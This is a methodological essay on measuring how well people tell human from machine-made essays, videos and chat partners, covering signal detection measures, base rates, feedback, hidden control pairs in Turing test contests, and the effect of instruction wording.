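When deepfakes were less common, participants caught a smaller proportion of them. The hit rate fell from 73.3% to 54.8%, and the false alarm rate fell from 28% to 16%. The table compares these results with two forecasts for the 20% mix, one where the rates stay the same and one where judges adopt the ideal criterion.

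| | 50% fake, observed | 20% fake, if rates had stayed the same | 20% fake, observed | 20% fake, ideal criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 73% | 73% | 55% | 28% |
| False alarms | 28% | 28% | 16% | 4% |
| Accuracy | 73% | 72% | 78% | 83% |
| c | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.48 | 1.16 |

Accuracy was about five percentage points higher in the second group, but that group missed 45% of the deepfakes, compared with 27% in the first. Its 78% accuracy is also slightly below the 80% that anyone could get by answering "real" every time. Reporting only accuracy would make the second group look better at spotting deepfakes.

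Average sensitivity (d′) was slightly lower with 20% deepfakes (1.19) than with an even split (1.29), but the difference was not significant. (These values average each participant's own d′ and are a little higher than the d′ calculated from the group's hit and false-alarm rates.) The reported test implies a 95% interval for the drop of roughly −0.1 to 0.3, so a modest loss of sensitivity is still possible. The criterion changed much more, by 1.66 standard deviations, and this change accounts for most of the rise in missed deepfakes.

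The judges still moved less than halfway to the ideal criterion. Solving the ideal rule for p gives the share that would justify a judge's cut-off:

implied share = 1/(1 + e^(c·d′))

The group with 20% deepfakes behaved like ideal observers who thought that 36% of the videos were fake. It seems more likely that the judges learned the true share incompletely, or were slow to act on it, than that they knew it and treated a missed deepfake as about 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm. If judges had weighed errors that way, the group with the even split, doing the same task, should have leaned clearly towards "fake", with a criterion of about −0.6, but its criterion was almost exactly 0.

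In the same study, Josephs and colleagues showed other participants deepfakes that software had distorted so that the faces rippled and warped. These were very easy to spot, with a d′ of almost 4, and participants caught 95% of them whether the distorted deepfakes made up half of the videos or a fifth. This is roughly what the formula predicts, because with such a high d′ the ideal criterion for the 20% mix is only 0.36, and moving the cut-off slightly loses few hits when the curves are far apart. So the share of machine items matters most when they are hard to recognise, as they now are in much of the work on AI text.

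### Rare targets and the effect of feedback

Psychologists have also found that people miss a larger proportion of targets when targets are rare, whether they are looking for weapons in luggage scans, tumours in medical images or the letter T among Ls. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues established this low-prevalence effect in experiments prompted by airport baggage screening. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) note in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that making targets rarer can by itself raise the miss rate from 10% to 30–40%.

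Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a condition in which 40–60% of trials contained a target with one in which 1–30% did, usually 2–5%. When targets were rarer, observers' criteria were more conservative by 1.80 standard deviations (Hedges' g, 95% interval 1.46 to 2.14). Sensitivity differed by 0.13 standard deviations, which was not significant. The shift in criteria grew by about half a standard deviation for each extra 10 percentage points between the two shares.

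The direction of the shift is hardly in doubt, but the average of 1.80 may be too high. Smaller studies tended to report bigger shifts, a common sign that studies with weak results went unpublished. Caruso and colleagues also had usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met their criteria.

The most useful result for someone designing a "spot the machine" study is that telling observers after every trial whether they were right made the shift larger by almost one standard deviation (0.97, with a wide interval of 0.08 to 1.86). Caruso and colleagues suggest that when targets are rare, most feedback confirms that "no target" was correct, which strengthens the habit of giving that answer. Feedback at the end of each block of trials made no reliable difference, but all six comparisons came from one publication.

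Without feedback, the shift can disappear or reverse. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments by Levari and colleagues in which people sorted items one at a time into two categories. As one category became rarer, people who got no feedback included more borderline items in it. One explanation is that a long run of "no" answers makes people doubt their idea of what they are looking for. In a face-matching task by Papesh and colleagues, people missed more of the rare mismatches only if they received feedback. In studies of road hazards and of cancerous blood cells, the shift also disappeared without feedback but didn't reverse.

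Judging whether a machine wrote an essay is closer to these sorting and matching tasks than to finding a T among Ls, and most studies of it give no feedback. Judges may therefore not become more reluctant to say "machine" just because the researcher includes fewer machine essays. If they don't notice the change, H and F may stay about the same and the linear rule may work fairly well. If they do notice, the results of Josephs and colleagues are a better guide.

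Search experiments suggest that people also miss rare targets because they stop looking sooner, which the bell-curve model leaves out. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (Peltier and Becker, 2017), 141 students looked for a T among 24 letter-like shapes. The hit rate minus the false-alarm rate was 0.56 when half the displays contained a T and 0.40 when 10% did. Students who searched longer before answering "absent" tended to do better with rare targets (a correlation of 0.79).

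A shift in the criterion alone may explain some of that fall from 0.56 to 0.40, because H − F shrinks as the criterion moves away from the midpoint, even if d′ stays the same. In the deepfake study, H − F fell from 0.45 to 0.39 with little change in d′. But a judge who expects only human essays might also read less of each one and so miss evidence near the end. Recording reading times takes little effort and would show whether this is happening.

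Remedies for the low-prevalence effect have mostly failed. Peltier and Becker describe seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues, including forcing observers to slow down and having two people search together. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped observers find more rare targets, but they also increased false alarms. This limits the benefit one can expect from slipping known faulty items into live review work.

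### Whether to tell judges the share

A researcher can tell judges the share of machine items, say nothing about it, or let them discover it through feedback. The judges' cut-off depends on the share they believe in, whether or not it is correct. Peltier and Becker describe an experiment by Schwark and colleagues in which observers were falsely told that they had missed a target on 20% of the trials where they had correctly answered "absent". The observers then found more of the real targets and raised more false alarms.

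Studies often don't tell judges what share of the items came from machines, so each judge has to guess. In *A Representative Study on Human Detection of Artificially Generated Media Across Countries* (Frank, Herbert and colleagues, 2023), about 3,000 people in the United States, Germany and China rated audio clips, images or news texts, exactly half of which came from machines. The participants knew that the set contained both human and machine items, but not the proportion. They rated most items as human in every country and for every type of media. Depending on the group, they rated 55–79% of the machine items and 58–77% of the human ones as human.

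Frank and colleagues conclude that the participants believed most of the samples to be human. That fairly describes the individual ratings, but it doesn't show what share of machine items people had assumed, because nobody asked them. American participants, for example, rated about 71% of the texts as human, but that doesn't necessarily mean they expected 29% to come from a machine. Their d′ was only 0.07 and their c was 0.57, so the formula above gives an implied share of 49%. When people can barely tell the items apart, a belief only just below 50% is enough to justify answering "human" most of the time. The same ratings could also come from people who expected an even split but disliked calling something fake, or who found the machine texts convincing.

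The simplest way to learn what judges assumed is to ask them. A question such as "Out of 100 essays like these, how many do you think a machine wrote?" takes a few seconds to answer. The question should not suggest a number. If judges answer it before the first essay and again after the last, the researcher can also see whether their estimate changed.

Telling judges the share of machine-written essays gives them all the same starting point and makes the ideal criterion easy to calculate. This works best if the computer draws each essay's type at random and the instructions say that every essay has, for example, a 50% chance of coming from a machine. If judges know that exactly 15 of 30 essays are machine-written, some will keep count. A judge who has already answered "machine" 15 times may then call the remaining essays human without reading them, and the answers will no longer be independent.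 But readers outside a study seldom know the share, so their criteria may be quite different from the judges'.

Judges may also give a stated share too little or too much weight. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested this with language models as the judges. Six models read German texts after a sentence stating that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts in the study came from an AI. Going from 20% to 80% should raise an ideal observer's log odds of "AI" by ln 16, or 2.77 nats (units of natural-log odds), for every text. Before the models were trained to act as assistants, their log odds shifted by only 0.18 to 1.40 nats. After that training, five of the six shifted by 3.67 to 10.93 nats and the sixth by 1.21. One trained model's shift fell from 10.65 to 5.61 nats when the sentence named the human share first. Laubrock treats 2.77 as a reference point, not a standard every sensible judge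 must meet. The people in the deepfake study shifted by about 0.6 nats where the ideal was 1.39, but they had learned the share from feedback instead of being told it.

Feedback after every item is a poor way to tell judges how common machine items are if the study aims to measure the skill they arrived with. It can also teach them which features identify machine items, so d′ may rise during the study. Feedback suits research on people who routinely find out whether they were right, such as moderators whose decisions go to appeal. Judges in such a study need time to settle on a cut-off. Peltier and Becker gave participants 50 practice trials with the same share of targets as the trials that followed.

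The results of a study of whether people can recognise machine writing at all are easiest to interpret if half the items are machine-written, the judges are told that the chance is 50%, and they get no feedback. For a study of what people would do in ordinary life, it is better to use a realistic share, not mention it to the judges, and ask them afterwards to estimate it. A researcher who can recruit two groups of judges can give each group a different share, as Josephs and colleagues did, to see how far the judges' behaviour depends on it.

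### Applying a result to a different mix

Readers can adjust a published result for a different share of machine items only if the study gives enough detail. *Indirect and Unconscious Deception Detection* recommends that lie-detection studies report accuracy for lies and truths separately, and state the proportions whenever they are unequal. The equivalent here is to publish H, F, the share of machine items, and what the judges knew about that share.

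The safest quantity to carry over from such a report is d′, since it changed little with the share in both the deepfake study and visual search. The criterion is much less stable. It is reasonable to forecast results for the new mix twice, once with the study's criterion and once with the ideal criterion, and to treat the two forecasts as a range. For the 20% mix in the deepfake study, the ranges were 28% to 73% for hits and 72% to 83% for accuracy, and the observed values of 55% and 78% fell inside them. Judges who get no feedback are likely to stay closer to their original criterion, and might move slightly away from the ideal one.

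Judges' rankings seem to stay fairly similar when the share of machine items changes. In Peltier and Becker's experiment, students who did well when half the displays contained a target also tended to do well when only 10% contained one (a correlation of 0.67). A test with half machine items can therefore help to pick out good judges for work in which machine items are rare, without the thousands of trials that a realistic test would need.

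The figure that changes most is the predictive value, the probability that an item really is a machine's when a judge says so:

predictive value = p·H/[p·H + (1 − p)·F]

Suppose that 1% of the videos on a website are deepfakes and that viewers flag 55% of deepfakes and 16% of real videos, as in the 20% condition. A viewer who watched 10,000 videos would flag 55 of the 100 deepfakes and 1,584 of the 9,900 real videos. Only 55 of the 1,639 flagged videos, or about 3%, would be deepfakes. If half the videos were deepfakes, the same rates would give a predictive value of 77%.

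Real viewers would probably be more cautious than this if they knew how rare deepfakes were, but most of the videos they flagged would still be real. With a d′ of 1.19 and a criterion of 1.5, they would catch 18% of the deepfakes and flag just under 2% of the real videos, and fewer than one in ten of the videos they flagged would be deepfakes. Much greater skill doesn't remove the problem either. Schnell calculates that if 1% of essays were AI-written, a detector that catches 95% of AI-written essays and clears 95% of human ones would be right about only 16% of the essays it flagged.

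Often nobody knows the share of machine items in the new setting. Eyewitness researchers have the same difficulty with guilty suspects in real lineups, and the Psychonomic Society describes recent work that estimates their share by fitting a signal detection model. A simpler version of the idea uses the proportion of items that people flag, q. Since q = p·H + (1 − p)·F, the share must be

p = (q − F)/(H − F)

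If moderators flag 20% of accounts, and their hit rate (H) and false-alarm rate (F) are again 55% and 16%, about 10% of the accounts are machines. But if F is really 12%, the share is about 19%. Estimating the share therefore requires measuring H and F under the moderators' own working conditions, by checking the true origin of random samples of the accounts they flagged and the accounts they passed.

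## Trials in which everything is human or everything is machine-made

A study with equal numbers of human and machine essays can still include a few trials that don't mix the two, such as a pair in which students wrote both essays. If judges say a machine wrote one of that pair, the reason must be their expectations, their habits or the style of the essays.

Turing suggested something similar in a 1952 BBC radio discussion. A jury of people who were not experts on machines would question a hidden party and decide whether it was a man or a machine. Each jury should judge many times and sometimes face a real man, which Turing said "will prevent them saying 'It must be a machine' every time" without proper thought (quoted in Shah and Warwick, *Distinguishing AI from Male/Female Dialogue*).

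Turing included real men so that the jury would judge each case carefully, but they also make it possible to measure the false-alarm rate, which is how often the jury mistakes a man for a machine. The machine's score can't be interpreted without that rate.

Turing's juries questioned one party at a time, so "a man" was sometimes the right answer. When judges question two parties side by side, the equivalent is a trial in which both parties are human. This is a catch trial if judges are allowed to answer "both human"; otherwise, it is an impossible item.

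### Hidden control pairs at Reading and Bletchley Park

In 2008, Kevin Warwick and Huma Shah ran the final of the Loebner Prize, a yearly chatbot contest, at the University of Reading. Judges chatted for five minutes with two hidden parties on a split screen. Some pairs were one human and one machine, but others were two humans or two machines. In *The Turing test is more than mere theatre* (Cambridge Blog, 2016), Shah calls it the first Turing test to hide pairs of the same kind among the mixed ones.

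The final's 96 paired conversations appear to include the controls. Turilli and Floridi (2008), who were among the 24 judges, report that each judge tested four pairs, which makes 96. *2008 Loebner Prize* (Shah, 2009) gives 12 tests for each finalist, or 60 mixed pairs for the five machines that took part. Adding the 24 human pairs leaves 12 machine pairs, the number of tests a sixth finalist would have had. That finalist could not attend, so the organisers filled the gap by pairing two chatbots, Elbot and Eugene Goostman. Controls therefore made up 36 of the 96 pairs, or 37.5%.

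The judges did not know about the controls. Warwick and Shah (2016) write in *The 2008 Reading University Turing Tests* that the human pairs were there to make sure judges paid attention and did not answer "one human, one machine" every time. The organisers also wanted to test whether unwarned judges would identify each party correctly by gut reaction.

Judges could answer that one, both or neither of the parties was a machine, but not all of them realised this. Turilli and Floridi's group found out only when Turilli became convinced, correctly, that both parties were computers. A judge who had the same suspicion but didn't ask might have called one of the machines human. Some of the "one of each" answers at Reading may therefore reflect a misunderstanding of the rules, but it is impossible to tell how many from the answers alone.

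Turilli and Floridi, from the same group, wrote that their questions immediately gave away both the humans and the machines. Shah and Warwick (2010) replied in *Hidden interlocutor misidentification in practical Turing Tests* that the group took part in nine of the 96 tests and was right less than 56% of the time, which is consistent with five correct out of nine. The judges had mistaken machines for humans and humans for machines without noticing.

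In one of the human pairs, the judge mistook a person for a machine. The judge opened both chats by asking whether the other party was a fan of science fiction. A woman answered "it depends" and stayed evasive, while a male international student kept returning the judge's questions. The judge decided that the woman was a man and the student was a machine, and gave the student 60 out of 100 for conversation, with the reason "missed some questions".

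Misjudging one party can also lead a judge to misjudge the other. A journalist from *The Times* took Eugene for a person in a mixed pair and later wrote that Eugene had been so convincing that the other party, a woman, must be the computer. That reasoning would be sound if every pair contained one human and one machine, but more than a third of the pairs at Reading were controls.

At Bletchley Park in 2012, Warwick, Shah and colleagues ran 180 tests, half of them controls:

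| Hidden parties | Number of tests |
|---|---|
| One machine and one human | 60 |
| Two humans | 30 |
| Two machines | 30 |
| A single machine | 30 |
| A single human | 30 |

In *Fundamental Artificial Intelligence*, Shah, Warwick and colleagues report the 90 tests that involved exactly one machine. In 60 of these, judges compared a human with a machine, and they failed to identify the machine in eight (13%), calling both parties human four times and swapping the two labels four times. In the other 30, judges chatted with a machine alone, and they failed to identify it in seven (23%), two of which they marked "unsure". Shah and colleagues conclude that the paired test is harder for machines. They may be right, but with counts this small the difference could easily be due to chance.

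The paper doesn't give the results of the other 90 tests, which would have made the first 90 much more informative. Judges identified 77% of the single machines. Their d′ was 2.0 if they also mistook 10% of the single humans for machines, but 1.0 if they mistook 40%.

Of the 24 human pairs at Reading, Shah and Warwick count 12 in which judges recognised a person as human but got that person's sex wrong. They give no count of the pairs in which judges took a person for a machine. *Human misidentification in Turing tests* (Warwick and Shah, 2015) presents a selection of transcripts from Bletchley Park in which judges did take a person for a machine. Warwick took part as a hidden human, and none of the six judges who questioned Warwick answered "human", according to Warwick and Shah in *The Future of Human-Machine Communications*. One of these judges apparently did not know the British sitcom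 *The Good Life* and could not make sense of Warwick's references to it.

A selection of mistakes can suggest why judges go wrong, but readers can tell how often they do only if the study publishes every answer to every control, including those in which the judge correctly recognised that both parties were human.

### The Royal Society test of 2014

Warwick and Shah used no controls in their 2014 trials at the Royal Society in London. Thirty judges each questioned five pairs, knowing that every pair contained one human and one machine. *The importance of a human viewpoint on computer natural language capabilities* (Warwick and Shah, 2016) reports that the judges confirmed by email that they had understood this. Yet the score sheet let them mark each party separately as human, machine or unsure.

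The organisers announced that Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed the Turing test because 10 of the 30 judges failed to identify it as a machine. That is 33%, just above the 30% in Turing's prediction. The case descriptions and totals in Warwick and Shah (2015), in *Can machines think?*, make it possible to reconstruct all 30 answers:

| Eugene marked as | Human marked as | Judges |
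|---|---|---|
| Machine | Human | 17 |
| Machine | Machine | 2 |
| Machine | Unsure | 1 |
| Human | Human | 4 |
| Human | Machine | 2 |
| Unsure | Human | 2 |
| Unsure | Machine | 1 |
| Unsure | Unsure | 1 |

Only six judges (20%) called Eugene human. The other four were unsure, and without them Eugene would have fallen well short of 30%. Even with them, one more correct answer would have lowered the figure to exactly 30%, which doesn't exceed Turing's mark. In a blog post, Shah (2017) recalls pleading in many emails for the test not to use the "unsure" score, and says the media backlash proved the point.

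Ten of the 30 answers also conflict with the instruction that each pair contained one human and one machine. Six judges gave both parties the same label. Four others were definite about one party and unsure about the other, although identifying one also identifies the other. The judges probably rated each conversation separately and forgot the rule, or never thought of using it. Telling judges the rule doesn't make a test a forced choice if the answer sheet allows other combinations.

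The judges' answers can be used to estimate what a forced choice would have produced. Four judges labelled one party and were unsure about the other. Giving the other party the opposite label brings the totals to 20 judges who were right and three who had the labels reversed. The remaining seven called both parties human, called both machines or were unsure about both. If these seven had split evenly, about 22% of all the judges would have picked Eugene as the human. The figure could range from 10% to 33%, depending on how the seven chose.

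Because judges marked the human in each pair separately, the test provides a false-alarm rate even without controls. If "unsure" counts as "not called a machine", judges called Eugene a machine in 20 of 30 cases and the human a machine in five of 30. These rates give a d′ of 1.40 and a criterion of 0.27. Eugene was therefore about as easy to spot as ELIZA was in the paired tests by Jones and Bergen, where ELIZA's d′ was 1.04 in five-minute games and 1.35 in longer ones. The comparison is rough because the judges and formats differed, but it summarizes Eugene's performance more usefully than whether 33% is a pass.

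### A hidden test with almost no purely human essays

A recent study of essays came close to using impossible items throughout. In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) asked 21 people to write two short opinion pieces each, one for remote work and one against. All of them had the same chatbot beside the writing area. Twelve saw a notice that an AI detection tool would analyse their work, and the other nine did not.

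Most writers pasted in what the chatbot wrote. Tabach scored how closely each essay matched a chatbot reply in the writer's session, with 1 meaning a complete copy. The median score was 0.978 for writers who had not been warned and 0.953 for those who had.

Judges then saw pairs of essays that took the same side, one from each group, and answered "Which one was written by a human?" They did not know that both writers had used, or could have used, a chatbot. The 251 judges made 1,999 choices and picked the warned writer's essay 54.13% of the time.

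Most pairs had no correct answer, although the paper's title is a question about whether humans can detect AI and one of its headings refers to "detection accuracy". When both writers have pasted chatbot text, choosing the warned writer's essay is no more accurate than choosing the other. The percentage also cannot be used to calculate a d′ for telling human from machine writing, because the study had no proper set of human essays to compare with the machine ones.

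The 54% can show whether something made the warned writers' essays look slightly more human. Tabach suggests that judges noticed a quality that measures such as sentence length and vocabulary miss. But one warned writer never sent the chatbot a message, and judges picked that person's two essays 72% and 76% of the time. Those pairs may well have had a right answer, which judges tended to choose. Without that writer, the warned group's share falls to 52.1%. The groups were also small, and Tabach acknowledges that treating all 1,999 choices as independent may overstate the evidence.

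The 41 essays appeared in about 98 pairs each on average, so if everyone had guessed, nearly all of them would have been chosen between 40% and 60% of the time. The actual rates ranged from 30% to 77%. Nine essays were chosen more than 60% of the time; if everyone had guessed, only about one would have been. Judges evidently shared some idea of what human writing looks like, and some essays fitted it much better than others.

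That idea may have been partly correct, because six of the 41 essays contained little or no chatbot text and judges may have recognised several of them. To find out how much agreement came from style alone, an analyst would need to remove every pair containing one of those six and recalculate the rates. A cleaner design would use only essays written entirely by a chatbot, so that no pair had a right answer.

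Confidence and reading time fit the same explanation. Judges who rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 picked the warned writer 57–58% of the time, slightly more often than judges overall. The fastest quarter of answers, given within 0.6 seconds of the end of a compulsory ten-second wait, split almost evenly. People who read more or felt surer agreed with each other more, but when both essays in a pair came from a chatbot, that agreement can't mean they were more often right.

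### How to score an impossible item

In a forced choice, answers to an impossible item should split evenly unless position or style biases judges. Showing each pair in both orders separates the two effects.

Suppose that 40 judges see two student essays, A and B, and must say which one a machine wrote. Half of them see A on the left, and half see it on the right:

| | Judges who pick A | Judges who pick B |
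|---|---|---|
| A on the left | 17 | 3 |
| A on the right | 11 | 9 |

Judges pick essay A 28 times (70%) and the essay on the left 26 times (65%). If all 40 judges had guessed, each count would fall between 14 and 26 about 96% of the time. The count for A is therefore reasonable evidence that it looks more machine-like, but the preference for the left could be luck. If the study had shown A only on the left, 17 out of 20 judges would have picked it, and the result could not have shown whether they were responding to the essay or its position.

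With many impossible pairs, it is easy to check whether position affected judges' choices, because every pair adds to the same count of left-hand choices. Checking the effect of style requires a separate count for each essay. Judges may favor one kind of essay in half the pairs and another kind in the rest, so an overall 50–50 split doesn't prove that everyone was guessing. The spread among Tabach's essays would have remained even if the two groups of writers had tied.

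Scoring is different when judges may say that neither or both of the items are machines. Now there is a right answer, but a judge can get it wrong without assuming that every pair contains one of each. Take the cautious judge from the section on answer formats, who calls 50% of machine essays and 16% of human essays "machine". If this judge considers each essay separately, the answers will be:

| Pair | "Neither is a machine" | "One is a machine" | "Both are machines" |
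|---|---|---|---|
| Two human essays | 71% | 27% | 3% |
| One of each | 42% | 50% | 8% |
| Two machine essays | 25% | 50% | 25% |

(The percentages are rounded.)

This judge says "one of each" for half of the pairs with two machine essays, even without expecting one of each. So that answer on a control pair is not by itself a sign of inattention. The Reading organisers feared that some judges might give it for every pair. Pairs with two human essays better distinguish such a judge from the cautious one, who says "one of each" for only 27% of them.

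Human pairs can also show whether the pairing itself leads judges to accuse someone. The researcher first measures the false-alarm rate F with single human essays. If judges treat the two essays in a pair separately, they should accuse exactly one writer in 2F(1 − F) of the human pairs. With F at 16%, that is the 27% in the table. If they accuse exactly one writer in 50% of the pairs, the format is producing extra accusations, most likely because judges compare the two essays and assume that a machine wrote the more machine-like one.

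A few controls aren't enough to tell whether an individual judge was paying attention. At Reading, 24 judges shared 24 human pairs, an average of one each, and even an attentive judge could easily have got one wrong. The controls could have shown how common the "one of each" answer was across the whole group, but the papers on the test leave out the full count.

It is useful to record confidence on every trial, because judges who are less confident on impossible pairs than on real ones can at least sense when a pair contains both human and machine work. Ideally, the two items in an impossible pair should be about as similar as the two in a real pair. Two almost identical student essays would make judges unsure simply because the essays differ so little.

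The reasons judges give are similarly useful. If a judge calls a student's essay "too polished to be human," the researcher has found a cue that misleads at least one person. If judges mention polish as often on impossible pairs as on real ones, it probably isn't what helps them on the real ones. Judges who have to give a reason may also make one up after choosing, so it is better to ask for reasons on both kinds of trial, not only the impossible ones.

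People can disagree over the same conversation even when both parties are human. One judge at Reading correctly recognised two women as human but took one of them, a teenager, for a man in his twenties. A professor who read the transcript years later thought the teenager was not human. A researcher relying on only one of these readers might have concluded either that her writing was machine-like or that it was obviously human.

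### Identical cups and line-ups without the culprit

Food researchers face the same problem when they ask people which of two products they prefer. To find out how many of these preferences are meaningful, they sometimes serve two identical samples and allow the answer "no preference". Most people still name a favourite, as Marchisano and colleagues reported in a 2003 paper, *Consumers Report Preferences When They Should Not*.

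The identical cups provide a baseline for the real comparison. For example, with identical cups, 35 out of 100 tasters might prefer the first, 35 the second, and 30 might have no preference. If an old and a new recipe then produce a split of 36, 35 and 29, the 71 stated preferences are no evidence that anyone noticed the change. If the split is 55, 15 and 30, tasters do seem to prefer one recipe, even though just as many have no preference as with the identical cups.

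Researchers can do much the same with essays by pairing two that the same model wrote from the same prompt and offering "no difference" as an answer. The share of judges who still call one human and the other machine-written is the baseline for that study's real pairs. The baseline trials should use the same kind of judges and the same wording as the real pairs, because both can affect how willing people are to say they see no difference.

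Police line-up experiments can show what happens when people look for someone who isn't there. Gary Wells's 1993 article *What Do We Know About Eyewitness Identification?* reports one in which two hundred people witnessed a staged crime. Half then saw a line-up of six that included the culprit, and the other half saw the same line-up with the culprit removed and not replaced. Everyone could decline to choose.

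| | Culprit present | Culprit removed |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the culprit | 54% | – |
| Chose the most popular innocent person | 13% | 38% |
| Chose another innocent person | 12% | 30% |
| Chose nobody | 21% | 32% |

When the culprit was removed from the line-up, the share of witnesses choosing nobody rose from 21% to 32%, and the other 68% identified an innocent person. If witnesses chose only people they recognised, those who would have picked the culprit should have picked nobody, and the share would have risen to 75%. More than half of the witnesses who identified an innocent person chose the same one, presumably the one who looked most like the culprit. Wells explains this as relative judgement, in which witnesses compare the members of a line-up with each other and choose the best match to their memory.

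A judge faced with two student essays may well do the same and accuse the student whose writing is closer to a chatbot's. As in the line-up, agreement among judges then doesn't protect the accused student, because the judges are all drawn to the same resemblance. The parallel suggests that offering "neither" will reduce false accusations but not end them, since the witnesses had an equivalent option. Warning witnesses that the culprit may be absent also helps.

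A witness in a line-up compares faces with the memory of one particular person, whereas a judge of essays has only a general idea of how machines write. The size of the effect in line-ups is therefore a poor guide to its size in "spot the machine" studies, and a researcher who needs that second figure has to measure it with controls.

### What these trials cost

In a forced choice, an impossible pair adds nothing to the estimate of d′. If 20 of 100 pairs are impossible, the estimate uses only the other 80, and its margin of error grows by about 12%. If half are impossible, as at Bletchley Park, it grows by about 41%. The loss of precision is much smaller when judges mark each item separately, because the two essays in a human pair still help measure F and the two in a machine pair still help measure H.

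Impossible items also usually involve some deception. Tabach calls the judges' task "intentionally deceptive" because the question implied that exactly one essay was human. The organisers at Reading said nothing about the controls, which is milder but can still mislead judges, as the journalist's reasoning shows. In either case, the researcher should explain the controls afterwards, and an ethics committee will normally want to know why the study needed them.

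Researchers can often run these trials without deceiving judges. The instructions could say, "A pair may contain two human essays, two machine essays or one of each." This is true, makes every trial answerable and still shows how often judges attribute a human essay to a machine. It cannot show what judges do when they firmly believe that one of the essays is a machine's, as they do in a standard forced choice. Asking which essay seems more machine-like is also honest, and measures the influence of style without asking judges to accuse anyone.

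Hidden controls stop working once judges know about them. After Turilli found a pair of two machines, the group knew that the usual rule didn't hold and could judge later pairs differently. A judge who discovers a trick may suspect one everywhere, and then answer "both" too often or stop trying on pairs that merely seem difficult. Judges who sit in the same room or come from the same online pool can also warn each other.

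The simplest protection is to use few impossible items and put them last. If each of 40 judges sees one impossible pair after all the real ones, nothing they notice about it can affect the main results. The researcher still gets 40 choices, which is enough, as in the example of essays A and B, to detect a strong preference for one essay but not a slight one. Judges may be tired by the end, so the researcher should compare their confidence on the last pair with their confidence on the real pairs just before it. A final question, such as "Did you think any of the pairs contained two humans or two machines?", identifies judges who had guessed that a pair was impossible.

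To measure how judges behave throughout a session, researchers have to spread the controls among the real trials, and it is safer to tell judges that such pairs exist. The number of these pairs should also be unpredictable, so that judges can't keep count.

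## Instructions, expectations and the pull to find a machine

A study's wording affects judges on every trial, not only on pairs with no right answer. The question "Which of these essays did a machine write?" gives the judge the job of finding a machine-written essay. Martin Orne, who studied hypnosis at Harvard Medical School, described the general problem in the early 1960s.

Orne had great trouble finding a task so pointless that people would refuse to do it unless they were hypnotised. *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (Orne, 1962) describes giving people about 2,000 sheets of random digits, each needing 224 additions, and telling them to keep working until the experimenter came back. The experimenter gave up before they did, after five and a half hours. In another version, people picked up a card after each sheet that told them to tear the sheet into at least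 32 pieces and start the next one. They carried on for hours, and said afterwards that they had taken it for a test of endurance or something similar. These were informal trials with three or four people in each group, but they show how readily participants assume that an experiment has a purpose.

Orne argued that participants try to work out a study's purpose and then behave in a way that helps the study succeed. Orne called the cues they use demand characteristics. These include rumours about the study, the recruitment notice, the experimenter's manner, the room and the procedure itself. In a "spot the machine" study, the cues might be an advertisement titled "Can you tell AI from human?", a consent form that mentions chatbots, and a question about which item is the machine.

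Such cues can produce results by themselves. Orne and a colleague, Karl Scheibe, left people alone for four hours in a well-lit room with comfortable chairs, iced water and a sandwich. Some had signed alarming release forms and had a red "panic button", as in experiments on sensory deprivation. The others learned that they were only a control group. On 13 of 14 measures, the people with the panic button looked more like victims of sensory deprivation, although nobody had been deprived of anything. (Only six of the differences were significant, and by a lenient standard.)

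But a judge who picks out a machine because the question implied there was one isn't necessarily trying to please anybody. Researchers normally know what is in their own study, so it is reasonable to believe them. If the implication is false, as it was for Tabach's pairs of chatbot essays, the researchers have misinformed the judge.

### Three effects of a warning

Suppose a teacher marks essays without thinking about AI, and then a colleague warns that some may be machine-written. The teacher starts to catch more machine essays. This could happen because the teacher now accuses on weaker evidence, or because the teacher reads more carefully. The two look the same in the hit rate:

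| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 31% | 7% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| After it, with a lower cut-off | 50% | 16% | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| After it, with more careful reading | 50% | 7% | 1.5 | 0.75 |

If the teacher catches more AI essays by lowering the cut-off for suspicion, the teacher also wrongly accuses more than twice as many students as before, whereas reading more carefully catches more AI essays without adding false accusations. Evaluators need human essays in both conditions to determine which change occurred. Reading times also help, since a judge who has only become more willing to accuse has no reason to read more slowly.

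The wish to please the researcher differs from the other two because it is a motive and can work through either of them. A judge who thinks the researcher hopes for observant readers may study each essay closely, or may just say "machine" more often. Another judge may think the study is meant to show how convincing AI has become, and label doubtful essays as human. Researchers can't detect this motive from hits and false alarms alone. They have to vary what judges believe the study is expected to find, and see whether the judges' answers change to match.

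Orne suspected that cues work best when they convey the experiment's purpose without making it obvious, which complicates even that test. Participants who fully realize what the experimenter wants may lean the other way in an effort to be honest.

### "Pick him out" and "he may not be there"

Research on police line-ups also offers some of the best evidence on wording. *Eyewitness Identification Procedures* (Wells, Small and colleagues, 1998) names a "lineups-as-experiments analogy" as one of the main themes in research on how to run line-ups.

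In 1981 Roy Malpass and Patricia Devine staged an act of vandalism and then showed live line-ups to 100 witnesses. Some instructions implied that the witness should choose someone, and others offered the option of choosing nobody. The vandal was present in half of the line-ups. Witnesses chose someone least often when they had the option to choose nobody and the vandal was absent. According to Florida Tech's *206 Eyewitness Errors*, the option reduced false identifications without making the culprit harder to identify.

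Later work supports the first half of that result more clearly than the second. Menne, Winter and colleagues (2022), in *A validation of the two-high threshold eyewitness identification model*, call instructions "one-sided" if they suggest that the culprit is in the line-up, and "two-sided" if they stress that the culprit may or may not be. When they reanalysed published experiments, their estimate of how often witnesses guess differed between the two wordings. *Measuring lineup fairness from eyewitness identification data* reports that one-sided instructions have consistently raised both correct and false identifications, as a lower cut-off would.

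This is easier to reconcile with Malpass and Devine's result under the model that Menne and colleagues use. In that model, a witness viewing a fair line-up that includes the culprit either recognises the culprit or doesn't. A witness who doesn't may guess, and the wording of the instructions changes how often witnesses guess. When the culprit is absent, a witness may notice the absence, and one who doesn't may guess in the same way.

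Suppose that a witness recognises a culprit half of the time and notices an absence one time in ten. Otherwise, the witness guesses 80% of the time after one-sided instructions and 40% after two-sided ones. The same arithmetic can be applied to essays, with a machine essay in place of the culprit:

| | One-sided | Two-sided |
|---|---|---|
| Target absent: picks an innocent person or essay | 72% | 36% |
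| Target among six: picks the target | 57% | 53% |
| Target in a pair: picks the target | 70% | 60% |
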